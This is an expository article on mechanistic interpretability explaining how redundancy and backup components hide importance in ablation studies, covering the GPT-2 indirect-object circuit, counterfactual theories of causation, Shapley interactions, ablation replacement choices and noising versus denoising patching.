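# Finding components that matter only when others are absent: causal attribution and knockouts in redundant networks

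## How redundancy hides important components

To find out what one part of a network does, researchers usually remove it and see how the output changes. Geneticists delete a gene and observe the organism. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their answers, do the same with a component, meaning any removable part of the model, such as a neuron, a connection or a whole layer. They call the removal an ablation or a knockout. They usually do this by replacing the component's output with a value that carries no useful information, often zero or an average, and running the rest of the network as normal.

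If removing a component changes the output, the component mattered. If the output stays the same, the component may still matter, because the network may have a second component that can do the same work. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, even though the behaviour depends on having at least one of them. This is usually called masking, and geneticists encountered it in pairs of genes with overlapping functions before anyone looked for it in language models.

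### Two toy networks

Two networks each contain the same two components, A and B. The first outputs 1 if at least one component works and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 only if both work.

| Removed | Output when either component is enough | Output when the network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The effect of a knockout is how much it lowers the intact network's output. In the either-or network, removing A or B alone has effect 0, but removing both has effect 1. Someone who tested the components one at a time would rule out both and have nothing left to explain the output. In the both-needed network, every knockout has effect 1. Testing one at a time finds both components, but their separate effects add up to 2, twice the intact network's output.

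The interaction is the effect of knocking out both components minus the sum of the effects of knocking out each one alone. It is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 for the either-or network and 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 for the network that needs both. If the two components' contributions add, the interaction is 0 and single knockouts are reliable.

These patterns also occur in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the either-or arrangement an OR gate, the both-needed one an AND gate and plain addition an ADDER gate. They sorted connections in the model into these three types, then removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. With OR gates, removing one connection had almost no effect. With AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as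 removing two, and with ADDER gates, removing two did far more damage than removing one. On the one task where they checked the gates against earlier findings about what each component does, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates tended to join components with different functions.

### Four situations that look alike

Knocking out a single component can have little effect for several reasons. In the simplest case, two components are both active in the intact network, and each supplies enough signal on its own to bring the output to its maximum, so removing one leaves the output unchanged.

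A dormant backup is a different arrangement. Here one component, the primary, does the work, and the other makes a difference only once the primary has gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a formula for the pure case. Let q be 1 while the primary is present and 0 after its removal, and let b be the same for the backup. The output is

q + (1 − q)b.

While q is 1, the second term is zero, so removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect on the output. Testing a component with no connection to the output would give the same results. When q is 0, however, the output is b.

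The formula multiplies out to q + b − qb, which is the either-or function again. The outputs in all four knockout states therefore match the first column of the table. Because the formula is symmetric, a researcher also cannot tell from the outputs which component is the backup. To distinguish a standby from two components working side by side, the researcher has to look inside the network and see which of them supplies the signal while both are present.

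Components can also hide each other by cancelling. Suppose A adds 2 to the output, while B takes A's signal as input and subtracts half of it, so the intact output is 1. Removing A also stops B's subtraction, so the output falls by only 1, to 0, although A was supplying 2. Removing B raises the output to 2, an effect of −1. Removing both gives an output of 0, an effect of 1. The interaction is 1 − (1 − 1) = +1, the same as in the either-or network, but here neither component takes over for the other. If B cancelled all of A's signal, removing A would have no effect.

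Components that compensate for each other can also differ in structure. Biologists call this degeneracy when the parts do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. A knockout can then look harmless on one set of test sentences and do damage on another, because the remaining component compensates for the missing one only on some inputs.

### What happens inside a transformer

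GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Twelve layers update these lists in turn, each with twelve attention heads followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it gives a weight to every earlier one, which is called "attending" to it, and brings over a transformed copy of the information there. An MLP layer works on each position separately.

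Both kinds of component add their output to the stream rather than overwriting it, and later components take the resulting sum as input. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and converts it into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can estimate how much a single head's own output adds to a logit, which is called the head's direct effect. Removing the head also changes the input to every later component, and those components may respond differently. If the removal shrinks the sum, normalisation scales up whatever remains. When such changes restore part of the lost output, researchers call it self-repair.

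### The indirect object circuit and its backups

The best-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the task and examined how GPT-2 small does it. The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

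They traced the behaviour to a circuit (a subset of components said to carry it out) of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The core of the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out, and outputs the other one.

- **Duplicate token heads** attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name has already appeared, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the next group's attention away from "John".
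- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit. There are three: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head.
- **Negative name mover heads**, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes.

The circuit contains a good example of degeneracy. A group called induction heads also passes on the position of the first "John", but in a different way, by attending to the word *after* it, with help from earlier heads that link each word to its predecessor. The same induction heads do a different job on repeated sequences of random tokens, where they help predict the next token.

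Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking that they had found all the name movers, because every group seemed to contain several copies of the same kind of head. They knocked out all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured again which heads directly affected the logits, they found a new set, and they labelled the eight strongest that belonged to no other group *backup name mover heads*.

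The eight heads given this label behave differently. Four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One, 11.2, favours the wrong name, and another, 9.7, attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the cut-off at eight was arbitrary. They guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but left the question open.

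Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the MLP layers, though its cause is less certain. Knocking out any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all eleven lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning that the model preferred the wrong name. This may be due to masking, or eleven modest losses may have added up. They did not investigate further.

Gong and colleagues later measured the name mover case in more detail, as a test for a method of finding backups. Their prompts start from a lower logit difference, and they set the removed heads' outputs to zero where Wang and colleagues had used averages. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. With the three name movers as one component and the eight backups as the other, their results fill in a real version of the toy table:

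| Removed | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.57 | – |
| 3 name movers | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| all 11 heads | 1.27 | 1.30 |

The interaction is 1.30 − (0.28 + 0.30) = 0.72, which is positive. The match with the either-or network is loose, since about half of the logit difference remains after all eleven heads are removed. Knocking out the whole known group of name movers, the obvious precaution, would have taught a researcher no more about the group's importance than knocking out one head at a time. Removing them together lowers the logit difference by 0.28, compared with a total of 0.30 when they are removed individually.

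The small drop hides large changes in direct effects. In the intact model, the three name movers contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, nearly all of it. After their removal, the backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. One backup, head 10.6, goes from 0.07 to 0.21, so it already had a small effect before the removal. The other 133 heads together go from lowering the logit difference by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, a change of about 1.17, which slightly exceeds the backups' gain of 1.11. The negative name movers probably contributed to this change. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that, with the name movers gone, these heads opposed the right answer less, and 10.7 even began to support it.

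So at least some of the apparent backup comes from heads that were already opposing the right answer and oppose it less once the name movers are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think this is the general explanation. They weakened a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise, whereas existing opposition should weaken in proportion to the signal removed. Of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach, seven responded in proportion, all in the direction expected from weakening opposition. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that the heads were opposing the right answer beforehand, because a head that always supports the answer, and supports it more as the name movers fade, would give the same kind of slope. Judging by its direct effect,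 head 10.6 could be one of these.

Both mechanisms seem to operate at once in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the ten heads that most strongly supported the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Increased support from other components accounted for 0.51 of this, reduced suppression for 0.32, and normalisation for the rest.

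How much a knockout hides also varies with model size. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, Gupta and colleagues compared removals that each took away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model compensated fully, and its output ended slightly higher than before the removal. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output fell by about 0.38 logits, partly because its suppressing heads had only 0.2 logits of suppression that could be lifted, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model.

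## What it can mean for a component to matter

Knocking out one component tests whether the output depends on it. In the either-or network, knocking out A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, yet at least one of them must be producing it. Philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Their revised definitions, and related ideas from game theory, provide several quantities that researchers can compute for a network, but these give different results even on the toy networks.

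### Dependence on a single component

Lewis gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Causation* (1973). If events c and e both happened, e *causally depends* on c when e would not have happened without c. Lewis counted c as a cause of e if a chain of one or more such dependences leads from c to e.

In the both-needed network, the output depends on each component, so both are causes. Causes are harder to identify in the either-or pattern, which philosophers call *overdetermination* when both causes are active and *preemption* when only one produces the effect. Lewis pointed out that in preemption, the effect depends on neither.

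The chain was meant to deal with preemption. Suppose a primary component sends a signal to the output and separately keeps a backup switched off. If the signal were lost on the way, the backup would stay off and the output would fail. The output therefore depends on the signal, and the signal depends on the primary, which makes the primary a cause. This reasoning fails if the loss of the signal itself turns the backup on. In a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy's rock had missed at the last moment, Billy's would have shattered the bottle anyway, so no chain leads from Suzy's throw to the shattering. A backup head in a later layer resembles Billy, because the primary's output is part of its input.

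Lewis declined to judge symmetrical overdetermination because he lacked firm intuitions about it. Three decades later, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), he conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis "breaks down in cases of redundant causation".

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this simple analysis along with its failures. Mueller classes the backup heads as preemption and thinks preemption is easier to find than overdetermination, since a researcher can remove the known components and see which others begin to matter. With overdetermination, the researcher has no known component to start from and may have to search over sets of components.

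Ordinary ablation finds the primary component only when the backup compensates incompletely, whereas Mueller expects it to find the primary and miss only the backup. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 11%, so a researcher would have found the name movers only with a fairly low threshold for importance.

One objection to Mueller is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. Mueller answers that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the misses would bias the whole picture. Another objection is that effects in networks are a matter of degree, so a redundant component should still have some measurable effect. Mueller grants that this is usually so, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But the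 effects may be very small, and researchers generally apply a cut-off that sorts components into those that matter and those that don't. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported a year later are good candidates for simultaneous overdetermination, although preemption would produce the same knockout results.

### Dependence with other components held fixed

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, allow the tester to change other parts of the system before checking for dependence. For a component A, their definition of an *actual cause* comes to this:

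1. A was active and the output occurred.
2. The tester can divide the variables into those on the active path from A to the output and those off it, and can find values for the off-path variables such that
   - (a) removing A now changes the output, and
   - (b) with A in place the output stays as it was, even if the tester makes only some of the off-path changes and resets any of the on-path variables to their original values.
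3. The candidate cause contains nothing superfluous.

Condition 2(b) stops the tester from manufacturing a dependence by interfering with the process that really produced the output.

Halpern and Pearl's first example, two arsonists with matches in a dry forest, has the same structure as the toy networks. When either match is enough, the tester switches B off. The output is then 1 with A and 0 without it, so A passes, and by symmetry so does B. When the fire needs both matches, removing either one changes the output with nothing else switched off. Both components in each network are therefore actual causes. This agrees with common sense, but it does not distinguish substitutes from partners.

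The definition does separate a dormant backup from a second active cause, provided the model includes the right variable. The outputs match, as before, but B's own signal differs between the two arrangements:

| Removed | Output in both arrangements | B's signal if B is active alongside A | B's signal if B is a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
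| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tester removes A to test the dormant B, the output depends on B, as 2(a) requires. But 2(b) requires the output to stay the same when the tester resets B's signal to its original value of 0. With A removed and B's signal at 0, the output is 0, so B is not an actual cause. An active B passes because its original signal was 1. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that a model can identify the real cause only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which candidate produced the outcome. In a murder trial, this variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. In a transformer, it can be a head's direct effect in the intact model.

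Actual causation concerns one run of the network. In the original run, B is dormant and contributes nothing to the output. Removing A creates a different run, in which B is active and the output depends on it completely. The *conditional effect* measures this dependence as the effect of removing a component after a stated set of others have been removed. B's conditional effect given the removal of A is 1, while its effect in the intact network is 0.

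Real components fit these categories only roughly, since the backup name movers already gave some support to the right answer in the intact model. A yes-or-no definition also needs a yes-or-no outcome, and the choice of outcome can change which category a component fits. In Gong and colleagues' knockouts of the name movers and the backups, the model needs both groups if the outcome is "the logit difference exceeds 2.4", because removing either one takes the difference below that level. If the threshold is 2, either group is enough, and if it is 1, the model needs neither.

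Whether a component counts as a cause can also depend on which replacement values are permitted. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, examines a later version of the definition, in which the tester may hold other variables only at their actual values. Under that version, A and B in the either-or network are a cause only jointly. Dyrkolbotn's counterexample is a poisoning in which Jane gives half a lethal dose and Julie a full one. Jane's dose counts as part of the cause if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. In a network, the alternative is whatever value the researcher substitutes during an ablation, so a weak component next to a strong one might count as part of the cause under one kind of ablation but not another.

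Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes or no with a *degree of responsibility*. It is 0 for anything that is not an actual cause and otherwise

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things the tester must change before the output depends on the component. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5 it is 1. In the either-or network the tester must first remove the other component, which gives 1/2. In the both-needed network each component gets 1.

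A dormant backup has responsibility 0. Chockler and Halpern assign 1/2 to Suzy, who corresponds to the primary. That value depends on excluding a test in which Billy throws accurately but somehow doesn't hit, which they regard as unreasonable. In a neural network, a researcher can easily run the equivalent test by freezing the backup's output at its original value while removing the primary. If this test is allowed, k is 0 and the primary's responsibility rises to 1.

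### Sharing out credit and measuring interaction

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, is the average amount a component raises the output when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components. To compute it, one removes all the components and adds them back one at a time in each order, recording how much each raises the output. Large networks have too many orders to try, so researchers estimate the value by sampling orders.

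Two components can be added in only two orders. In the either-or network, the first component added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages 1/2 across the two orders. In the both-needed network, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each again averages 1/2. The Shapley value is therefore the same whether the components can replace each other or are both needed.

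The interaction does distinguish them. Write e(S) for the effect of removing a set S. A technique called Möbius inversion splits the effects of sets into a separate contribution for every group of components T:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) e(S), summed over all subsets S of T,

where |S| is the number of components in S and removing nothing has effect 0. For a single component this is just its knockout effect. For a pair it is e(AB) − e(A) − e(B), the interaction defined earlier, which is +1 for the substitutes and −1 for the partners. It also equals B's conditional effect given A's removal, minus B's effect in the intact network.

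For two components, A's Shapley value is e(A) + ½I(AB). This is 0 + ½ in one toy network and 1 − ½ in the other, so the values match only because the formula adds the single effect and the interaction together. On Gong and colleagues' figures, the Shapley value is 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. These values are almost equal, although the name movers directly contributed more than four times as much as the backups in the intact model.

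The interaction also has weaknesses. The cancelling pair described earlier, in which A adds 2 and B subtracts half of it, also has an interaction of +1. The Shapley values are more informative here. They are 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the negative value identifies B as a counterweight, a component that opposes another's signal. Testing only pairs can also miss redundancy in larger groups. If any one of three components is enough, removing one or two of them has no effect, so every pair has an interaction of 0 and only the three-way term is +1.

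| Quantity | Either-or, both active | Either-or, B dormant | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A or B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual cause | A and B | A only | A and B |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | A 1/2 (or 1, if the tester may freeze B), B 0 | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Interaction | +1 | +1 | −1 |

### Is one score per pair enough?

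The sign of an interaction depends on whether one removes components from the full network or adds them to an empty one. In the either-or network, removing both components has a larger effect than the two separate removals combined, but adding both has a smaller effect than the two separate additions combined. Papers that start from the empty network therefore give positive scores to partners ("synergy") and negative scores to substitutes ("redundancy"), the opposite of papers that start from the full network.

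*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) splits the power of a gate's inputs over its output into the three parts named in the title. The split can depend heavily on whether the inputs start on or off. For an OR gate whose inputs are each on with probability p, the formulas give a redundant part of 1 − p, a synergistic part of p and no unique part. When the inputs are nearly always off, switching on either one changes the output. When they are nearly always on, as in an intact network, the output changes only if both are switched off.

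Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed score per pair conflates these kinds of contribution, and propose three numbers per component instead. They measure how much adding a component to each combination of the other components improves performance.

- **Unique (U)** is the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundant (R)** is the gain when the component is added alone, minus U.
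- **Synergistic (S)** is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when added alone.

For each component, (U, R, S) is (0, 1, 0) in the either-or network and (0, 0, 1) in the both-needed one.

Their proof uses a function of three random binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any input with a coin flip makes the output unpredictable, so knowing only one or two inputs doesn't help predict it. Some standard pair scores are 0 for every pair. Others are +1/4 when the correct output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0, so the same cooperation looks like synergy on half the input combinations and redundancy on the rest. The three-part version gives each input the scores (0, 0, 1/2).

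This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues limit it to cases where the whole effect comes from groups of three or more. The changing sign also arises because they computed the pair scores on the output but their own score on the prediction error. Computed on the error, the Shapley interaction index, one of the scores they criticise, is +1/4 for every input. Knocking out inputs from the intact function also detects the partnership. Removing one or two inputs raises the expected error from 0 to 1/2, so each pair has an interaction of 1/2 − (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/2. The example is better evidence against measuring a pair in only one context than against signed scores in general.

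They also tested the method on artificial data with known roles. Its estimates correlated well with the true values for unique contributions (0.98) and for synergy between pairs (0.91), but poorly for redundancy (0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs). This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for masked components.

Aghilar and colleagues took ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of keeping each head or replacing it with an average. For each pair of heads, S is the strongest synergy in any context and R is the strongest redundancy in any context, so a pair can score on both.

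| Pairs of heads | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| duplicate token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| name movers with each other | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition with each other | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The first two rows fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, in which induction and duplicate token heads supply much the same information to the S-inhibition heads. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but the name movers show more synergy than redundancy in these figures. When the researchers extended the analysis to 26 heads, the name movers' redundancy was slightly higher than their synergy, at 0.236 against 0.203, so the classification depends partly on which heads the analysis includes.

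They also emphasise heads such as 10.0, which lowered the logit difference by 0.24 when restored alone but raised it by 0.78 in its best context. They conclude that testing heads one at a time would miss it. But their test of a single head restores it while the other nine are missing, and a name mover can do little without the heads that direct its attention. An ordinary knockout is a different test, because it removes one head from the intact model.

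Their reading of negative U is also doubtful. Head 9.6 has a U of −1.21, meaning that restoring it makes the answer worse in some context. They connect this with backup behaviour, but a counterweight would produce the same pattern. In the cancelling pair, B scores (−1, 1, 0), which includes a full point of "redundancy" although B cannot replace A. In the 26-head analysis, the largest R scores by far, 3.07 and 2.70, belong to the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, which oppose the right answer in the intact model. A high R can therefore indicate either opposition or substitution.

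### Matching the quantity to the question

The right quantity depends on what the researcher wants to do. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit, but a share of 1/2 does not reveal whether the network can do without the component. Four common practical questions call for other measures:

| Question | Quantity to measure | Either-or network | Both-needed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which components produced this output? | Actual causes, using each component's own signal; degree of responsibility for a graded answer | A and B if both were active, only A if B was dormant | A and B |
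| What happens if A fails? | A's effect in the intact network, then B's conditional effect | No change, but the output now depends entirely on B | The output is lost |
| What must be removed to eliminate an ability? | The smallest set whose joint ablation eliminates it | A and B together | Either one |
| What can be removed to compress the network? | The largest set whose joint ablation does almost no harm | Either one, but not both | Neither |

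## Choosing how to remove a component

In the toy networks, a removed component outputs 0. A real attention head outputs a long list of numbers, and a researcher has to decide what to replace them with. This choice can determine whether a component looks important, and therefore whether another component seems to be compensating for its removal.

### What to put in the component's place

A component's output on a given input is its average over some set of inputs plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to compare the two simplest ways to replace the output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes both parts, while mean ablation sets it to the average, which removes only the deviation.

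Zero ablation needs no reference data, but it can disrupt later components that rely on the removed component's average output as a fixed offset, even if that output carried no information about the input. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave noisy results on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and used mean ablation instead.

Mean ablation removes different information depending on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This average contains no information about which names are in the original sentence, and no signal that a name has occurred twice, because no reference sentence repeats a name. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved that signal, since all of them repeat one. The average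 still preserves grammatical information, because they averaged each template separately and a given position has the same grammatical role throughout a template.

Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another input. The component can produce this value, but the value carries information about the wrong sentence. If a name mover's output comes from a sentence about Anna, it raises the logit of "Anna" while the rest of the network is processing a sentence about Mary. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this *spoofing* and distinguishes it from *deletion*, the loss of information about the actual input. Researchers usually want to measure only deletion, but a knockout measures both effects together.

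Li and Janson's remedy is *optimal ablation*, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They measure damage as the average distance between the ablated and intact models' predictions, and find the constant by gradient descent. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs and can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage that zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond this minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

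On the IOI task, this extra damage made up most of the damage measured with the older methods. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The average and the deviation | Nothing | Later components lose an offset they rely on |
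| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference set | Whatever is constant across it | The average may be a value no input produces |
| Resampled value | Information about this input | The average, plus another input's deviation | The new value conflicts with the rest of the network |
| Optimal constant | Whatever varies across the task | The most helpful fixed value | The constant may supply what the task always needs |

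The last risk matters in redundant networks. Suppose the both-needed toy network receives only inputs on which A is 1. The least damaging constant for A is then 1, so removing A appears harmless. Mean ablation over the same inputs has the same flaw. Fitting also favours constants that activate a backup, because this reduces the damage, so optimal ablation could make masking worse. In joint ablation, the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, and Li and Janson consider it infeasible to refit the constants for every candidate set in a search.

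Zero ablation is still sometimes reasonable. *Thinking Sparks!* used much more varied text than the IOI templates to study attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason. The versions of mean ablation practical in that setting often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the paper used zero ablation. It interpreted a large effect as showing only that the model needs the head's complete output, including its average.

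### States the network never normally enters

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots the values that individual neurons take and finds some with two separate peaks, neither at zero. For these neurons, both zero and the mean can fall between the peaks, so the paper proposes using the most common value instead. In the language model Mistral 7B, replacing the values of a random half of the attention neurons reduced the accuracy of the model's top prediction from 60% to 51% with the most common value, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. Resampling reduced it to 27% or less, but the substitute values came from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, which is a much harsher test than resampling from a matched sentence.

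A combination of activations can be new even when each value comes from a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a layer's normal states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal states. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Resampling one head while leaving the others unchanged mixes states in the same way.

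This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that normal inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small two-class classifier with a hidden unit that is inactive on every normal input. They then added the average difference between the classes to examples of one class, a standard way of testing what a network represents. The network's output switched to the other class, as expected, but for one of the two examples the switch came entirely from the normally inactive unit. The test therefore seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on normal inputs. In a knockout experiment, a unit like this could be mistaken for a dormant backup.

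Gong and colleagues compared four replacements by ranking heads in GPT-2 small by their single-knockout effects. They scored each ranking on how well it picked out the known IOI backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691, random noise with the head's usual mean and spread 0.699, and mean ablation 0.753. When they ranked the heads with the name movers already removed, all four replacements scored between 0.941 and 0.974. Removing the name movers first therefore improved the rankings more than choosing a better replacement did, and it left little difference between the replacements.

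Tests of whole circuits, which ablate everything outside the circuit at once, can be much more sensitive to the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searched for circuits by replacing ablated activations with values from altered prompts, then retested some of them with mean ablation. In the retest on a task about Python documentation, two circuits scored 0.00 and another scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") from five Pythia models. The circuits retained on average about 90% or more of each model's accuracy with resampling, but their accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.51 with zero ablation.

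One precaution is to repeat a knockout with a second replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did when it reran its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. The two effects then need to be compared directly. In one Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits had a small advantage when tested on words as common as those used to extract them. This advantage was statistically significant under resampling but not under zero ablation, yet the difference between the two results was not significant.

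### Noising and denoising

Resampling is most precise when the substitute value comes from a *corrupted* prompt, a copy of the original (clean) prompt with one relevant thing changed. The experiment can then run in either direction. *Noising* runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts the component's value from the corrupted one, to see whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the clean value, to see whether the behaviour returns. An ordinary knockout resembles noising, since it damages one component in an otherwise intact run.

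Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two directions find different components. In the toy networks, let A and B both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

- **Either-or network.** Noising A leaves B at 1, so the output stays at 1 and A looks unimportant. Denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1, which reveals A.
- **Both-needed network.** Noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, which reveals A. Denoising A leaves B at 0, so the output stays at 0 and A looks unimportant.

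By symmetry, the same holds for B. Noising misses substitutes and denoising misses partners.

Denoising misses dormant backups, however. If B is one, its signal in the clean run is 0, so inserting that signal into the corrupted run changes nothing. Denoising therefore finds only the primary, and noising finds neither component.

| Effect on the output | Either-or, both active | Either-or, B dormant | Both needed |
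|---|---|---|---|
| Noising A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising can also credit a late component with the work of an earlier one. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's contribution. Denoising the head alone does not restore it. Noising shows that both components matter.

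Patching in either direction detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. If "John and Mary … John" becomes "John and Mary … Mary", the right answer changes but a name still occurs twice. A head that only registers whether a name is repeated has the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones removes the repetition, so patching can detect that head too. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small prompt changes for exploring what each component does and broad ones for confirming a whole circuit.

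They generally prefer corrupted prompts to zero or mean ablation, partly because the substituted values tend to be closer to normal. Li and Janson's results support this. For the median component, optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as corrupted prompts, so there was little spoofing left to remove. But they point out that each task needs its own suitable corruption, which may be impossible to design for broad behaviours. A corrupted prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the substituted value may still contain useful information about the original prompt.

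### Why the two directions disagree

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the exact difference between noising and denoising. Their argument relies on the residual stream, which lets other information flow around whatever component a researcher patches. For an attention head, this *bypass* consists of the stream entering its layer and the other heads in that layer.

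Write Y(m, r) for the model's output, where m is 1 if the component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value, and r is the same for the bypass. There are four possible runs:

- Y(1, 1) is the clean run.
- Y(0, 1) is the noising run.
- Y(1, 0) is the denoising run.
- Y(0, 0) is the corrupted run.

Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*, which is what the component achieves while the bypass stays corrupted:

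pure effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0).

Noising measures what the component contributes while the bypass is clean:

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1).

Subtracting the pure effect from the noising effect leaves

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0),

so the noising effect equals the pure effect plus an interaction between the component and its bypass. In the either-or network with both components active, this is 0 = 1 + (−1). In the both-needed network, it is 1 = 0 + 1.

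The interaction is 0 when the later computation adds the two contributions, because every term cancels if Y(m, r) = f(m) + g(r). It is also 0 if the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts, as a dormant backup does.

For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the interaction:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the model's output over the region between the four runs. The interaction therefore tends to be small when the prompts are similar or the later computation is nearly linear. As the patched values of six IOI heads moved gradually from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion.

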